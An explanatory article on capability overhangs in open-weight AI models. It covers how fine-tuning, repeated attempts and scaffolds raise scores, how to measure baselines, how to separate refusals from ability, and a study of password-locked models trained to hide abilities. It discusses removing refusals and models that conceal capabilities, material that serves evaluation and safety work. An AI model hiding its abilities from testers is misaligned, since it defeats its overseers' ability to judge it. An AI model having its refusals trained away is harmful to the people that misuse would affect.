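# Capability overhangs in open-weight AI models: how fine-tuning and extra reasoning raise scores above reported levels

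## What a capability overhang is

In early 2023, Stanford researchers spent about $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights had leaked, on examples that a commercial OpenAI model had written. In their own blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 pairings and the OpenAI model won 89, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) in *Import AI 321*.

A capability overhang is the difference between what a model scores as released and what it can score after further work. Alpaca is a loose illustration. It nearly tied a competitor with 175 billion parameters despite having only 7 billion, but the comparison covers one set of instructions, and Clark thought the resemblance might be superficial. The comparison also includes no score for LLaMA before the extra training that produced Alpaca, so the size of the overhang is unknown.

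A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A default evaluation tests the model as released, with ordinary prompts, few attempts at each question and no further training. Elicitation is any effort to get the best performance a model is capable of on a task, and the overhang is the resulting increase over the default score.

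### The definition as a formula

Let S(M) be the score of the released model M on some task. A modification m is anything a user does to the model or builds around it: a better prompt, a tool, more training, repeated attempts, or several of these at once. The overhang at budget B is then

overhang(B) = max { S(m(M)) : cost(m) ≤ B } − S(M)

or, in words, the best score over all modifications that cost at most B, minus the default score. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of programming problems by default. For $100 a user can either fine-tune it and reach 35% or let it try repeatedly and reach 30%, and for $1,000 the user can do both properly and reach 50%. The overhang is 15 percentage points at $100 and 30 points at $1,000.

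By definition, the overhang is never negative, because leaving the model unchanged is an option within any budget, and it never shrinks as the budget grows. It also cannot exceed the gap between the default score and a perfect score. If a model already gets 95% on a test, that test can show an overhang of at most 5 points, however much the model might improve on harder questions. Because nobody can try every modification, a measured overhang is a lower bound on the true one, leaving aside luck and measurement error.

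The size of a capability overhang depends on the task. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys published results on "post-training enhancements", techniques that raise performance after the main training. One case is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions and then adjusted towards answers that people prefer. This greatly improved how well the model followed instructions but didn't improve its performance on many other language benchmarks.

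An overhang also depends on the budget and what it covers. The budget might be a sum of money or eight hours on one graphics processor, and it may or may not include the wages of the person doing the work. Davidson and colleagues counted only computation, and found that fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training and sometimes under 0.01%. They cite an estimate of around $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. For a training run of that size, those percentages come to $500,000 and $5,000. Some enhancements needed no training but made each answer up to 100 times as expensive to produce, which matters little for a single demonstration but would be prohibitive for a mass-market service.

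Finally, an overhang depends on the date, because the maximum is taken over known methods and people keep finding new ones. For example, asking a model to reason step by step requires no new weights, but nobody could use the method until someone thought of it, and Davidson and colleagues point to several later papers that improved on it. An overhang is therefore specific to a model, a task, a budget and a state of knowledge, and a claim that some model "has a large overhang" leaves most of these unspecified. An overhang can also shrink if the developer raises the default score by doing more of the elicitation before release and the best reachable score stays the same.

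### How people raise a score

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are worked examples of the task done well, called demonstrations, and the training adjusts the model's weights so that its output becomes more like them. The Stanford group did this with LLaMA. According to Clark, the demonstrations cost about $500 and the training about $100.

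Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked examples. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. The scorer is often a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. A unit test can verify a computer program by running the code and comparing its output with the correct output, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof. The word "verifier" is also used more loosely. One "verifier" among the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues survey is a second trained model that rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the one it rates highest. Such a verifier can be wrong, which a good proof checker almost never is.

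Other methods leave the weights unchanged and use more inference-time compute, the computation that goes into answering. The user can let the model reason for longer, or sample many answers and choose among them. The user can also run the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. For a programming task, a simple scaffold might ask the model for code, run that code, show the model any error message and ask for a correction, repeating until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

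Access to tools can raise a model's scores a great deal. Toolformer, another case from the survey, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training computation. Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which had taken roughly 20 times as much computation to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. These are old models, and current ones are commonly already trained to use tools, so the same fine-tuning is unlikely to produce as large a gain today.

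### Three sources of a higher score

A modified model may score higher because it has stopped refusing. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and if a test counts refusals as failures, the original model's score depends on both its willingness to answer and its ability. A model that declines half the questions and answers the rest correctly scores 50%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half wrong. The first model could reach 100% if it stopped refusing, without getting better at the subject.

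The modification may instead bring out an ability the model already had. Few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question, is close to a pure case. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could already do whatever it does with the examples, although the examples may themselves provide useful information. Fine-tuning can work similarly, by making the model do regularly what it used to do only occasionally.

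A model may also score higher after fine-tuning because it has learned something new. Davidson and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text, using about 10% as much computation as the original training. With that much additional material, it is hard to argue that fine-tuning only uncovered abilities the model already had.

Most real cases mix eliciting and teaching, and the two are hard to separate in Alpaca. A hundred dollars of training seems too little to teach a model much about the world, which suggests that LLaMA already had most of the capabilities Alpaca displayed and mainly lacked the tendency to follow instructions. But Clark suspected that Alpaca did well because its training pushed it to imitate a far more expensive model, which sounds more like teaching. A score of 90 to 89 is consistent with both explanations.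 A small body of theory addresses how to tell eliciting from teaching in general.

The formula counts the points gained, regardless of whether the ability was already in the weights or had to be learned. That is mostly right for judging what a released model could do in the wrong hands, since the user gets the higher score either way. The cause matters more for prediction, because an ability already in the weights may need only a handful of examples to appear, whereas a new one requires training data that someone must have.

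### Counting repeated attempts

Letting a model try again is the simplest modification, and it has a standard measure. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A tester could run k attempts and see whether any of them worked, but a single batch gives a very noisy answer. The usual procedure is to make a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and compute

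pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible batch of k attempts from the n that the tester ran. The numerator counts the batches that contain only failures. Their ratio is the share of batches in which nothing worked, and one minus that share is the estimate.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts at a problem, then for k = 1 there are 12 possible batches, 9 of them failures, so pass@1 = 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. For k = 4 there are C(12, 4) = 495 batches, and C(9, 4) = 126 of them contain no success, so pass@4 = 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. Computing 1 − 0.75⁴ from the success rate of 0.25 gives about 0.68 instead. This shortcut is too low on average because it treats a rate estimated from 12 attempts as the true rate. For k = 10 the formula gives exactly 1, since any ten of these twelve attempts must include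 a success, but that result reflects the small sample and doesn't guarantee a success in the next ten attempts. For a whole benchmark, the tester computes pass@k for each problem and averages the results.

In this example, three more tries raise the score by about 50 points without changing any weights. But pass@4 counts a problem as solved if any of the four answers is right, and the user still has to work out which one to keep. A user with a reliable verifier can get the whole gain. Otherwise, pass@4 is an upper limit, and the actual gain depends on how well a cruder rule, such as taking the most common answer, picks out the right one.

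### Other meanings of "overhang"

AI forecasters used the word "overhang" well before it referred to test scores. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman on what happens if software, not hardware, holds back human-level AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the missing ideas. By the time somebody found them, the available computing power would far exceed what one such system needs, and its owners could run many copies, or faster and larger versions, at once. Sandberg and Shulman called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and argued that it would make a late breakthrough more abrupt than an early one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term similarly, as a situation in which enough hardware for many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives.

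*Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, applies the related term in its title to new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post, reports that researchers were using several incompatible definitions and recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time.

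The term "capability overhang" refers to unused capacity in the model rather than in the machines. It was in use by March 2023, when Clark wrote in the same newsletter issue that GPT-4, like GPT-3 before it, had a capability overhang. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew at release how much the model could do, and that users would find out together over the following years. The definition above builds on this idea, adding a score and a budget so that people can measure the overhang.

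The phrase has since acquired a commercial meaning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses it for the gap between what current AI tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. The company compared subscribers on the same paid plan and found that those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median subscriber. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) changes the definition slightly, replacing customers' use with the value that people, businesses and countries actually capture. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, kept encountering the idea at Davos that January.

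This is a lag in adoption, and it can change independently of the overhang in test scores. If every customer used a model to the limit of its default performance, the adoption gap would close, but the overhang in test scores would remain because nobody would have tried what the model could do with more training. OpenAI acknowledges that its usage figures do not measure the most its tools can do. Courses and better products close an adoption gap, but finding the limit of what a model can do requires harder testing.

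### Why open weights make the matter sharper

Any model can have an overhang, but a company that keeps the weights and sells access has some control over who explores that overhang. It decides whether customers may fine-tune the model and on what data, and it can limit or charge for repeated attempts, monitor for misuse, and change or withdraw the model.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model on anything, including data that weaken its refusals. No provider counts the attempts, so the only practical limits are the holder's own hardware, money and patience. These limits matter for the largest models, which a home computer cannot run, and they are why the definition includes a budget. Licence terms still apply, but Clark observed of Alpaca, whose makers could not license it for commercial use, that criminal organisations would hardly care. Davidson and colleagues make the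 broader point that very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but a wide range of people can afford to enhance one. Much of that work is harmless or useful, such as adapting a model to a specialised job. Having the weights also lets outside researchers measure an overhang without the developer's permission.

Developers also can't recall open weights after releasing them. They can take down the download page, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. If a closed model turns out to be more capable than its tests suggested, its developer can add safeguards the following week. With open weights, anyone who kept a copy can apply methods developed a year later, so the relevant overhang depends on the methods available at that later date.

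## Setting the baseline and expressing the gain

An overhang is the modified model's score minus the default score, so an error in the default score changes the overhang by the same amount. If a model's true score as released is 50% and a tester records 40%, every overhang measured from that baseline is ten points too large. Under-measuring the modified model makes the overhang too small, but this is probably rarer, since someone who has just invented a training method tends to examine the trained model's failures more closely than the original's.

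### What the default score depends on

The tester has to decide which model counts as the baseline. Developers often release both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 500 mathematics problems. The base model scored 64.3% and the instruct model 82.9%. A version that another group had trained from the base model using reinforcement learning scored 79.4%. That is 15 points above the base model but 3.5 points below the instruct model, which anyone could already download. Someone judging what a release makes possible should start from the best version released.

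The prompt and the answer format affect scores because a program usually does the marking. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve language models by choosing their training data. Its largest relative gain took a small model, Ministral-3-3B, from 23.65% to 38.46% on medical questions. The original model often failed to end its answer with an option letter, so part of that 15-point gain came from learning the format rather than medicine. A person reading the original answers might have found the right choice in many of them. Scores below chance can be a sign of the same problem. *PostTrainBench* (2026) has AI agents train other models, and almost all the resulting models scored under 25% on a science test. Guessing would give about 25%, so some of the low scores probably came from answers the program could not mark.

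The number of attempts can change the gain even if both models get the same number. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared several trained models with their originals on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. DeepScaleR, a model trained with RL, beat its original by 9.0 points when each model had one attempt, but by only 0.2 points when each had ten. For s1.1-7B, which had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the gain rose from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. Giving the modified model ten attempts and the original only one would combine the effects of two modifications, the training and the extra attempts.

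A token limit caps the length of a model's answer, measured in tokens (word fragments). Models that reason at length can hit the limit before they reach a conclusion, and the marking program then counts the answer as wrong. In the published evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. If a tight limit cuts off the original model more often than the modified one, training that only shortened answers will appear to have improved the model's mathematics. A limit can also hide a real gain. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, and a fixed limit made the most effective of them look like the most destructive, because that training had changed the style of the model's answers.

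Many recent open-weight models also let the user choose how long the model reasons before it answers. If a tester runs the original on its low setting and the modified version on its high one, the measured gain will include any improvement a user could get from the original by changing that setting. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, can have a similar effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared nine models on three mathematics tests and found that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points. They recommend finding the best setting for each model separately, since a setting that suits the modified version may lower the original's score.

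The baseline also includes tools and scaffolds. In *PostTrainBench*, the same model generally scored higher in its developer's own scaffold than in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, scoring 17.1% in its developer's scaffold and 17.3% in OpenCode. Most configurations had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

A better prompt counts as a modification under the definition of an overhang, and one that takes very few resources. It helps to report three scores: the released model with its developer's recommended settings, the same weights with the best prompt and settings the tester could find, and the fine-tuned model tested in the same way. The difference between the first and third scores is the overhang, and the difference between the second and third is the gain from fine-tuning. Fixing a broken answer parser doesn't change the model, so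 the points it recovers belong in all three scores.

### Re-measuring published gains

In 2025 two groups re-examined published claims that RL had improved the reasoning of open-weight models. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the trained models on the same hardware and software, running each model ten times on the small tests. Many of the claims concerned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its large reasoning model. One project, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from training it with RL. In the re-test, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the three OpenRS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

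The best of the three scored 2.6 points above the baseline, but this gain is smaller than its standard error. Individual runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points for the starting model and 7.7 points for the OpenRS version. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is √(4.8² + 7.7²)/√10, or about 2.9 points. DeepScaleR scored 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Its lead over the baseline is 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It also kept an 8-point lead on the 2025 edition of the competition, while some other models that had improved on the 2024 problems lost much of their advantage. These standard errors cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same 30 questions, and the choice of questions adds further uncertainty.

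A single run is close to useless for detecting a modest gain on a test where one extra correct answer adds over 3 points. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Two standard evaluation programs scored s1.1-7B at 22.2% and 17.7%, though they gave another model identical scores.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models, however, held up well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, while two models fine-tuned from it this way scored 30.5% and 53.0%. On AIME 2025, the three models scored 7.3%, 26.0% and 41.0%, respectively. These gains are too large for noise to plausibly explain. The re-examination casts doubt on a particular group of RL results on small models, and on treating a 3-point improvement from a single run as an overhang.

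Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared RL papers with the developers' official figures or with independent measurements. Most of the baselines were well below those figures, and in quite a few papers the trained model scored lower than the original model did when someone else tested it. They attributed the shortfalls to mundane causes such as the wrong answer format, poor parsing, an unsuitable temperature or a different token limit. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, which also found gains from random rewards, reported that RL with correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the set of 500 problems by 28.8 points, from a baseline of about 49%. If the true baseline is the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, more than half of the gain disappears.

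That subtraction isn't entirely fair, because the "before" and "after" scores come from different laboratories. A better testing procedure might have raised the trained model's score too. A fair comparison would test both models with the same procedure, but that requires the trained weights, which Chandak and colleagues ended by asking researchers to publish. I think the safest reading is that the size of the gains in the seven papers is unknown, not that the gains were false.

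A year later, Xu and colleagues took a more direct approach. They measured the overhang of an unchanged model by running the original Qwen3-8B through the full procedure again as though it were a newly trained version. With one answer per problem and a setting meant to remove randomness, the model appeared to gain 6 problems out of 200 and lose 9. Most of the changed verdicts came from how the server processes many requests together. Sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%.

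More attempts per problem did not make the baseline reliable. Researchers sometimes say that training has expanded a model's abilities when the original model fails a problem in every one of many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. Xu and colleagues tested the original model twice, with 128 attempts at each problem in each test. It failed 25 competition problems completely in the first test, then solved 7 of those 25 in the second. A trained model has to beat that rate to show new ability. To address this, they pool many independent evaluations of the original model into one baseline and test each problem against it.

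Training adds its own randomness, since two runs of the same recipe can produce models of different quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the number of training runs needed to establish a gain if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points: 16 runs for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. The figures match the textbook formula for comparing two averages,

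n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of runs of each kind, σ the standard deviation between runs, δ the gain, and the two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. If the baseline is a fixed model whose score the tester already knows precisely, only one of the averages varies and half as many runs will do.

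The definition of an overhang uses the best score over all the modifications tried, so random error tends to inflate the measured gain. If a tester tries 20 modifications that have no effect, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 will average about 9 points above the true score. Retesting the best modification on questions that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

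### Separating refusal from inability

A default score depends on both a model's willingness to answer and its ability, so it can't show whether a model failed a set of chemistry questions because it refused to answer or because it didn't know the answers. Someone with the weights may need little effort to get answers that a model knows but refuses to give, but they will have to teach a model that doesn't know them.

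The research organisation FAR.AI, in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, defines a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests that it answers. A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy would have an effective score of 3% at 5% compliance and 57% at 95% compliance. A larger model with 80% accuracy would go from 4% to 76% at the same two compliance rates. The gap between the two scores is 54 points for the first model and 72 for the second, even though the safeguards work equally well in both, because the larger model knows more. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that the gap widens with size in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

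Multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent. The product overstates the risk if the model mostly refuses questions it could have answered well, and understates it if the model mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong. Reporting both rates separately is more informative.

Measuring accuracy separately takes care because a model that refuses gives no answer to mark. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* used multiple-choice chemistry questions that indicate relevant knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger safety filters, and then measured compliance on realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered between 70% and 75% of the questions correctly and complied with half of the requests. The testers used this method as a substitute because they had no access to versions of the models from before safety training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation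 Safety Evaluations* (2025) criticizes companies and outside evaluators for often testing either before or after adding safeguards, and rarely both. Refusal rates are also noisy. Xu and colleagues found that using too few test requests produced a false 10-point fall in refusals.

### Expressing the gain in training compute

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare across tests. Going from 50% to 60% on an easy quiz may be far easier than going from 5% to 15% on research mathematics. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps.

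1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one, since nobody is likely to train a new model just to find out. One of their cases shows how to estimate the answer. OpenAI researchers had trained a verifier to choose among a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Having people mark each step of the reasoning, and not only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points, from 52% to 60%. With the ordinary verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 72%, a gain of 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain from the 8-point improvement is 200^(8/20),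 or about 8.

The gain in points is in the exponent of the compute-equivalent gain, so errors in the baseline are magnified. If the test had scored both models with the ordinary verifier 4 points too low, the true improvement would be 4 points and the compute-equivalent gain would be 200^(4/20), or just under 3.

Davidson and colleagues used a fit of this kind only when they could not make a simpler comparison. They first looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, because the ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, and the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

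The survey sorted enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Most of the enhancements it could quantify improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer, compared with before |
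|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: learning to use a web browser | Tools | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought: reasoning step by step | Prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that searches over possible actions | Scaffolding | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier rating 100 solutions | Choosing solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
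| Orca: imitating a larger model's explanations | Data | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, so a current model's default score already includes part of the gain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but took their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique. The researchers who wrote those papers had reason to pick flattering tests, and when a test allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest gain. The benchmarks are also often narrow. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on some tests, but it showed no gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

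Some of the larger figures reflect the method more than the enhancement. If extra training compute barely helps on a test, even a small improvement will look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. The straight-line fit gave one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high. Their figures for chain of thought came from a Google model family whose largest model had too little training for its size. When they repeated the estimate with another family and mostly less mathematical tests, the gains fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless result.

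The survey measured compute but not human labour. The step-by-step marking in the worked example took only about 0.001% of the original training compute, but it needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements but had too little data to say how steep they are. They also proposed a safety buffer for release decisions because future enhancements might make a model more dangerous. Eli and Joel tried to project future gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warned that the attempt involved a lot of guesswork.

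For an open-weight model today, I would report the gain in points first and add a compute-equivalent figure only if its family includes several sizes with known training compute.

### Enhancements on agent tasks

Compute-equivalent gain works badly for agents, because a model without tools often can't do the task, and more training compute would not give it a web browser. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran its own experiment and reported success rates instead. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 groups, including programming, fixing faulty servers and answering research questions, and did not use them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point more tokens no longer helped.

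METR first tested the raw version of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold that could only run commands and code, where it solved 5% of the tasks. In the same scaffold, the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 after further training solved 30%. METR then improved the scaffold for that version with better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of about 6 points either way.

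OpenAI's training made about as much difference as moving the full agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues guess that GPT-4 used around ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the effect might correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10. METR tentatively concluded that competent training for agent work captures most of the easy gains and that dramatic further improvements are hard to get.

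METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% baseline is probably too low and OpenAI's contribution too large. The second increase may be too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered only supervised fine-tuning. Someone with the weights would have neither restriction. METR also didn't try training the agent on human demonstrations. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold for the baseline could have created an apparent overhang.

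METR had a different experience with OpenAI's later o1 models. A small amount of work on the scaffold improved their performance substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities in the time it had. This counts against the idea that developers leave little room for improvement. The o1 models were a new kind that reasoned at length, and METR's existing scaffolds may not have suited them.

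More recent work suggests that success on a single attempt is too narrow a measure for agents. According to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), base models in a light scaffold already solve many agent tasks, and with enough attempts they often solve more than their post-trained versions do. Further training mainly made success more reliable. If that was also true of GPT-4, much of the rise from 5% to 30% was a gain in reliability. METR ran most tasks only once per agent, so its figures can't show whether it was.

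### What an overhang figure needs beside it

A reader can use a reported overhang if the report states:

- the exact model and version that served as the baseline, and whether the developer had released a stronger version;
- the prompt, answer format, marking method, number of attempts, token limit, temperature, reasoning setting and tools, for the original and the modified model alike, with a reason for any difference;
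- the score of the unmodified weights with the best prompt and settings found, next to the plain default score;
- refusals as a separate count, with accuracy measured on questions that the model will answer;
- the budget, including failed trials and people's time, and the date, since later methods may do better;
- how many times the tester ran the evaluation and how many times the training, with the spread of each (Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for at least ten evaluation runs on small tests);
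- how large a "gain" the unchanged model shows when it goes through the same procedure twice;
- how many modifications the tester tried, and whether the winning score comes from fresh questions;
- the raw scores behind any compute-equivalent gain, the models used for comparison, and whether the figure is an estimate or a lower bound.

Publishing the individual answers, and the modified weights where that is safe, lets someone else check the rest.

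## Fine-tuning on a few examples

A small fine-tuning run is a cheap way to change an open-weight model's weights. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 graphics processors, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost around $20 at $3 per GPU-hour. The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

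### The steps of a run

To choose training examples, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace (the working a model produces before its answer) and a solution for each. They discarded questions with formatting faults and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. A model can nearly reproduce the solution to an easy question, so training on it changes little. From the 24,496 questions left, they drew 1,000 across about 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. They also removed questions whose wording overlapped with the tests.

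Next, the training program measures how far the model is from writing each demonstration itself. It shows the model the question and the demonstration up to some point, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss for one demonstration is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the demonstration, and the sum runs over all T of them. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from places where the model would have written something else. Muennighoff and colleagues counted the loss on traces and solutions but not on questions, because the model does not need to learn to write questions.

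The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. The s1 run did this 315 times, using 16 demonstrations at a time, and went through the whole set five times. It adjusted all 32 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA might train one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two smaller tables contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

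Whoever fine-tunes the model also has to decide when to stop training. Each pass over the same demonstrations lowers the training loss, but eventually the model starts memorising their wording. The usual remedy is to score the model after each pass on examples held out of training and keep the version that scores best. The final test uses a third set of questions, including tasks that differ from the demonstrations in subject and format.

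### Why so few examples can matter

The 1,000 demonstrations in s1 contain 4.7 million tokens, whereas a model like Qwen2.5 read trillions in its original training. That is too little text to teach it much new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model could already reason and that their training activated the ability. Demonstrations can change a model's habits, such as writing out its working at length and checking intermediate results, and one habit affects the answers to thousands of different problems.

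The training data offer some support for this. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process. If the model had mainly been learning facts and answers, so many errors should have hurt its performance more. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a wrong solution can contain plenty of correct mathematics. Other tests are needed to tell whether such gains come from an ability the model already had or one it learned during fine-tuning.

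A small number of examples can still contain a lot of text. Demonstrations in s1 average 4,700 tokens, and training on each token adjusts the model slightly. A multiple-choice question with its answer letter provides only one token to learn from, which carries at most two bits of information if there are four options. Training on a few hundred such questions is therefore a much weaker intervention than training on a few hundred long solutions.

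### Restoring an ability that researchers hid

Nobody knows the best score an ordinary model can reach, so a tester can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out all of its abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a model to hide abilities. It gave good answers when a particular sentence, the password, appeared before and after the question, and otherwise imitated the answers of a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do. They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and measured how much of that score came back.

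They locked models with 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters.

On tasks that call for long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because each example carries little information and is easy to memorise. When training on a single demonstration, the researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes over it and kept whichever number gave the best test score averaged over three runs. Choosing by test score inflates the results slightly, but hardly enough to explain gains of this size.

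Fine-tuning recovered less of the locked model's ability when the demonstrations were poor, and adding more of them didn't fix this. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety test that Anthropic ran on Claude 3, in which the demonstrations came from an earlier Claude. The same problem arises for any model that is better at a task than the people available to demonstrate it.

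The locked model also stayed below its full score at explaining mistakes in code, even after fine-tuning on good reference explanations. The strong model had learned this behaviour through RL and could write better explanations than the references. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its full score.

Restoring one ability tended to restore others. Training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance across the other branches just as well as training on demonstrations from all of them. When a model had both coding and mathematics locked, demonstrations of either one also helped with the other. Giving each subject its own password made little difference to this transfer, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Transfer is useful to testers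 because they may have demonstrations for a harmless part of a subject but not for the part that matters.

#### When rewards were enough

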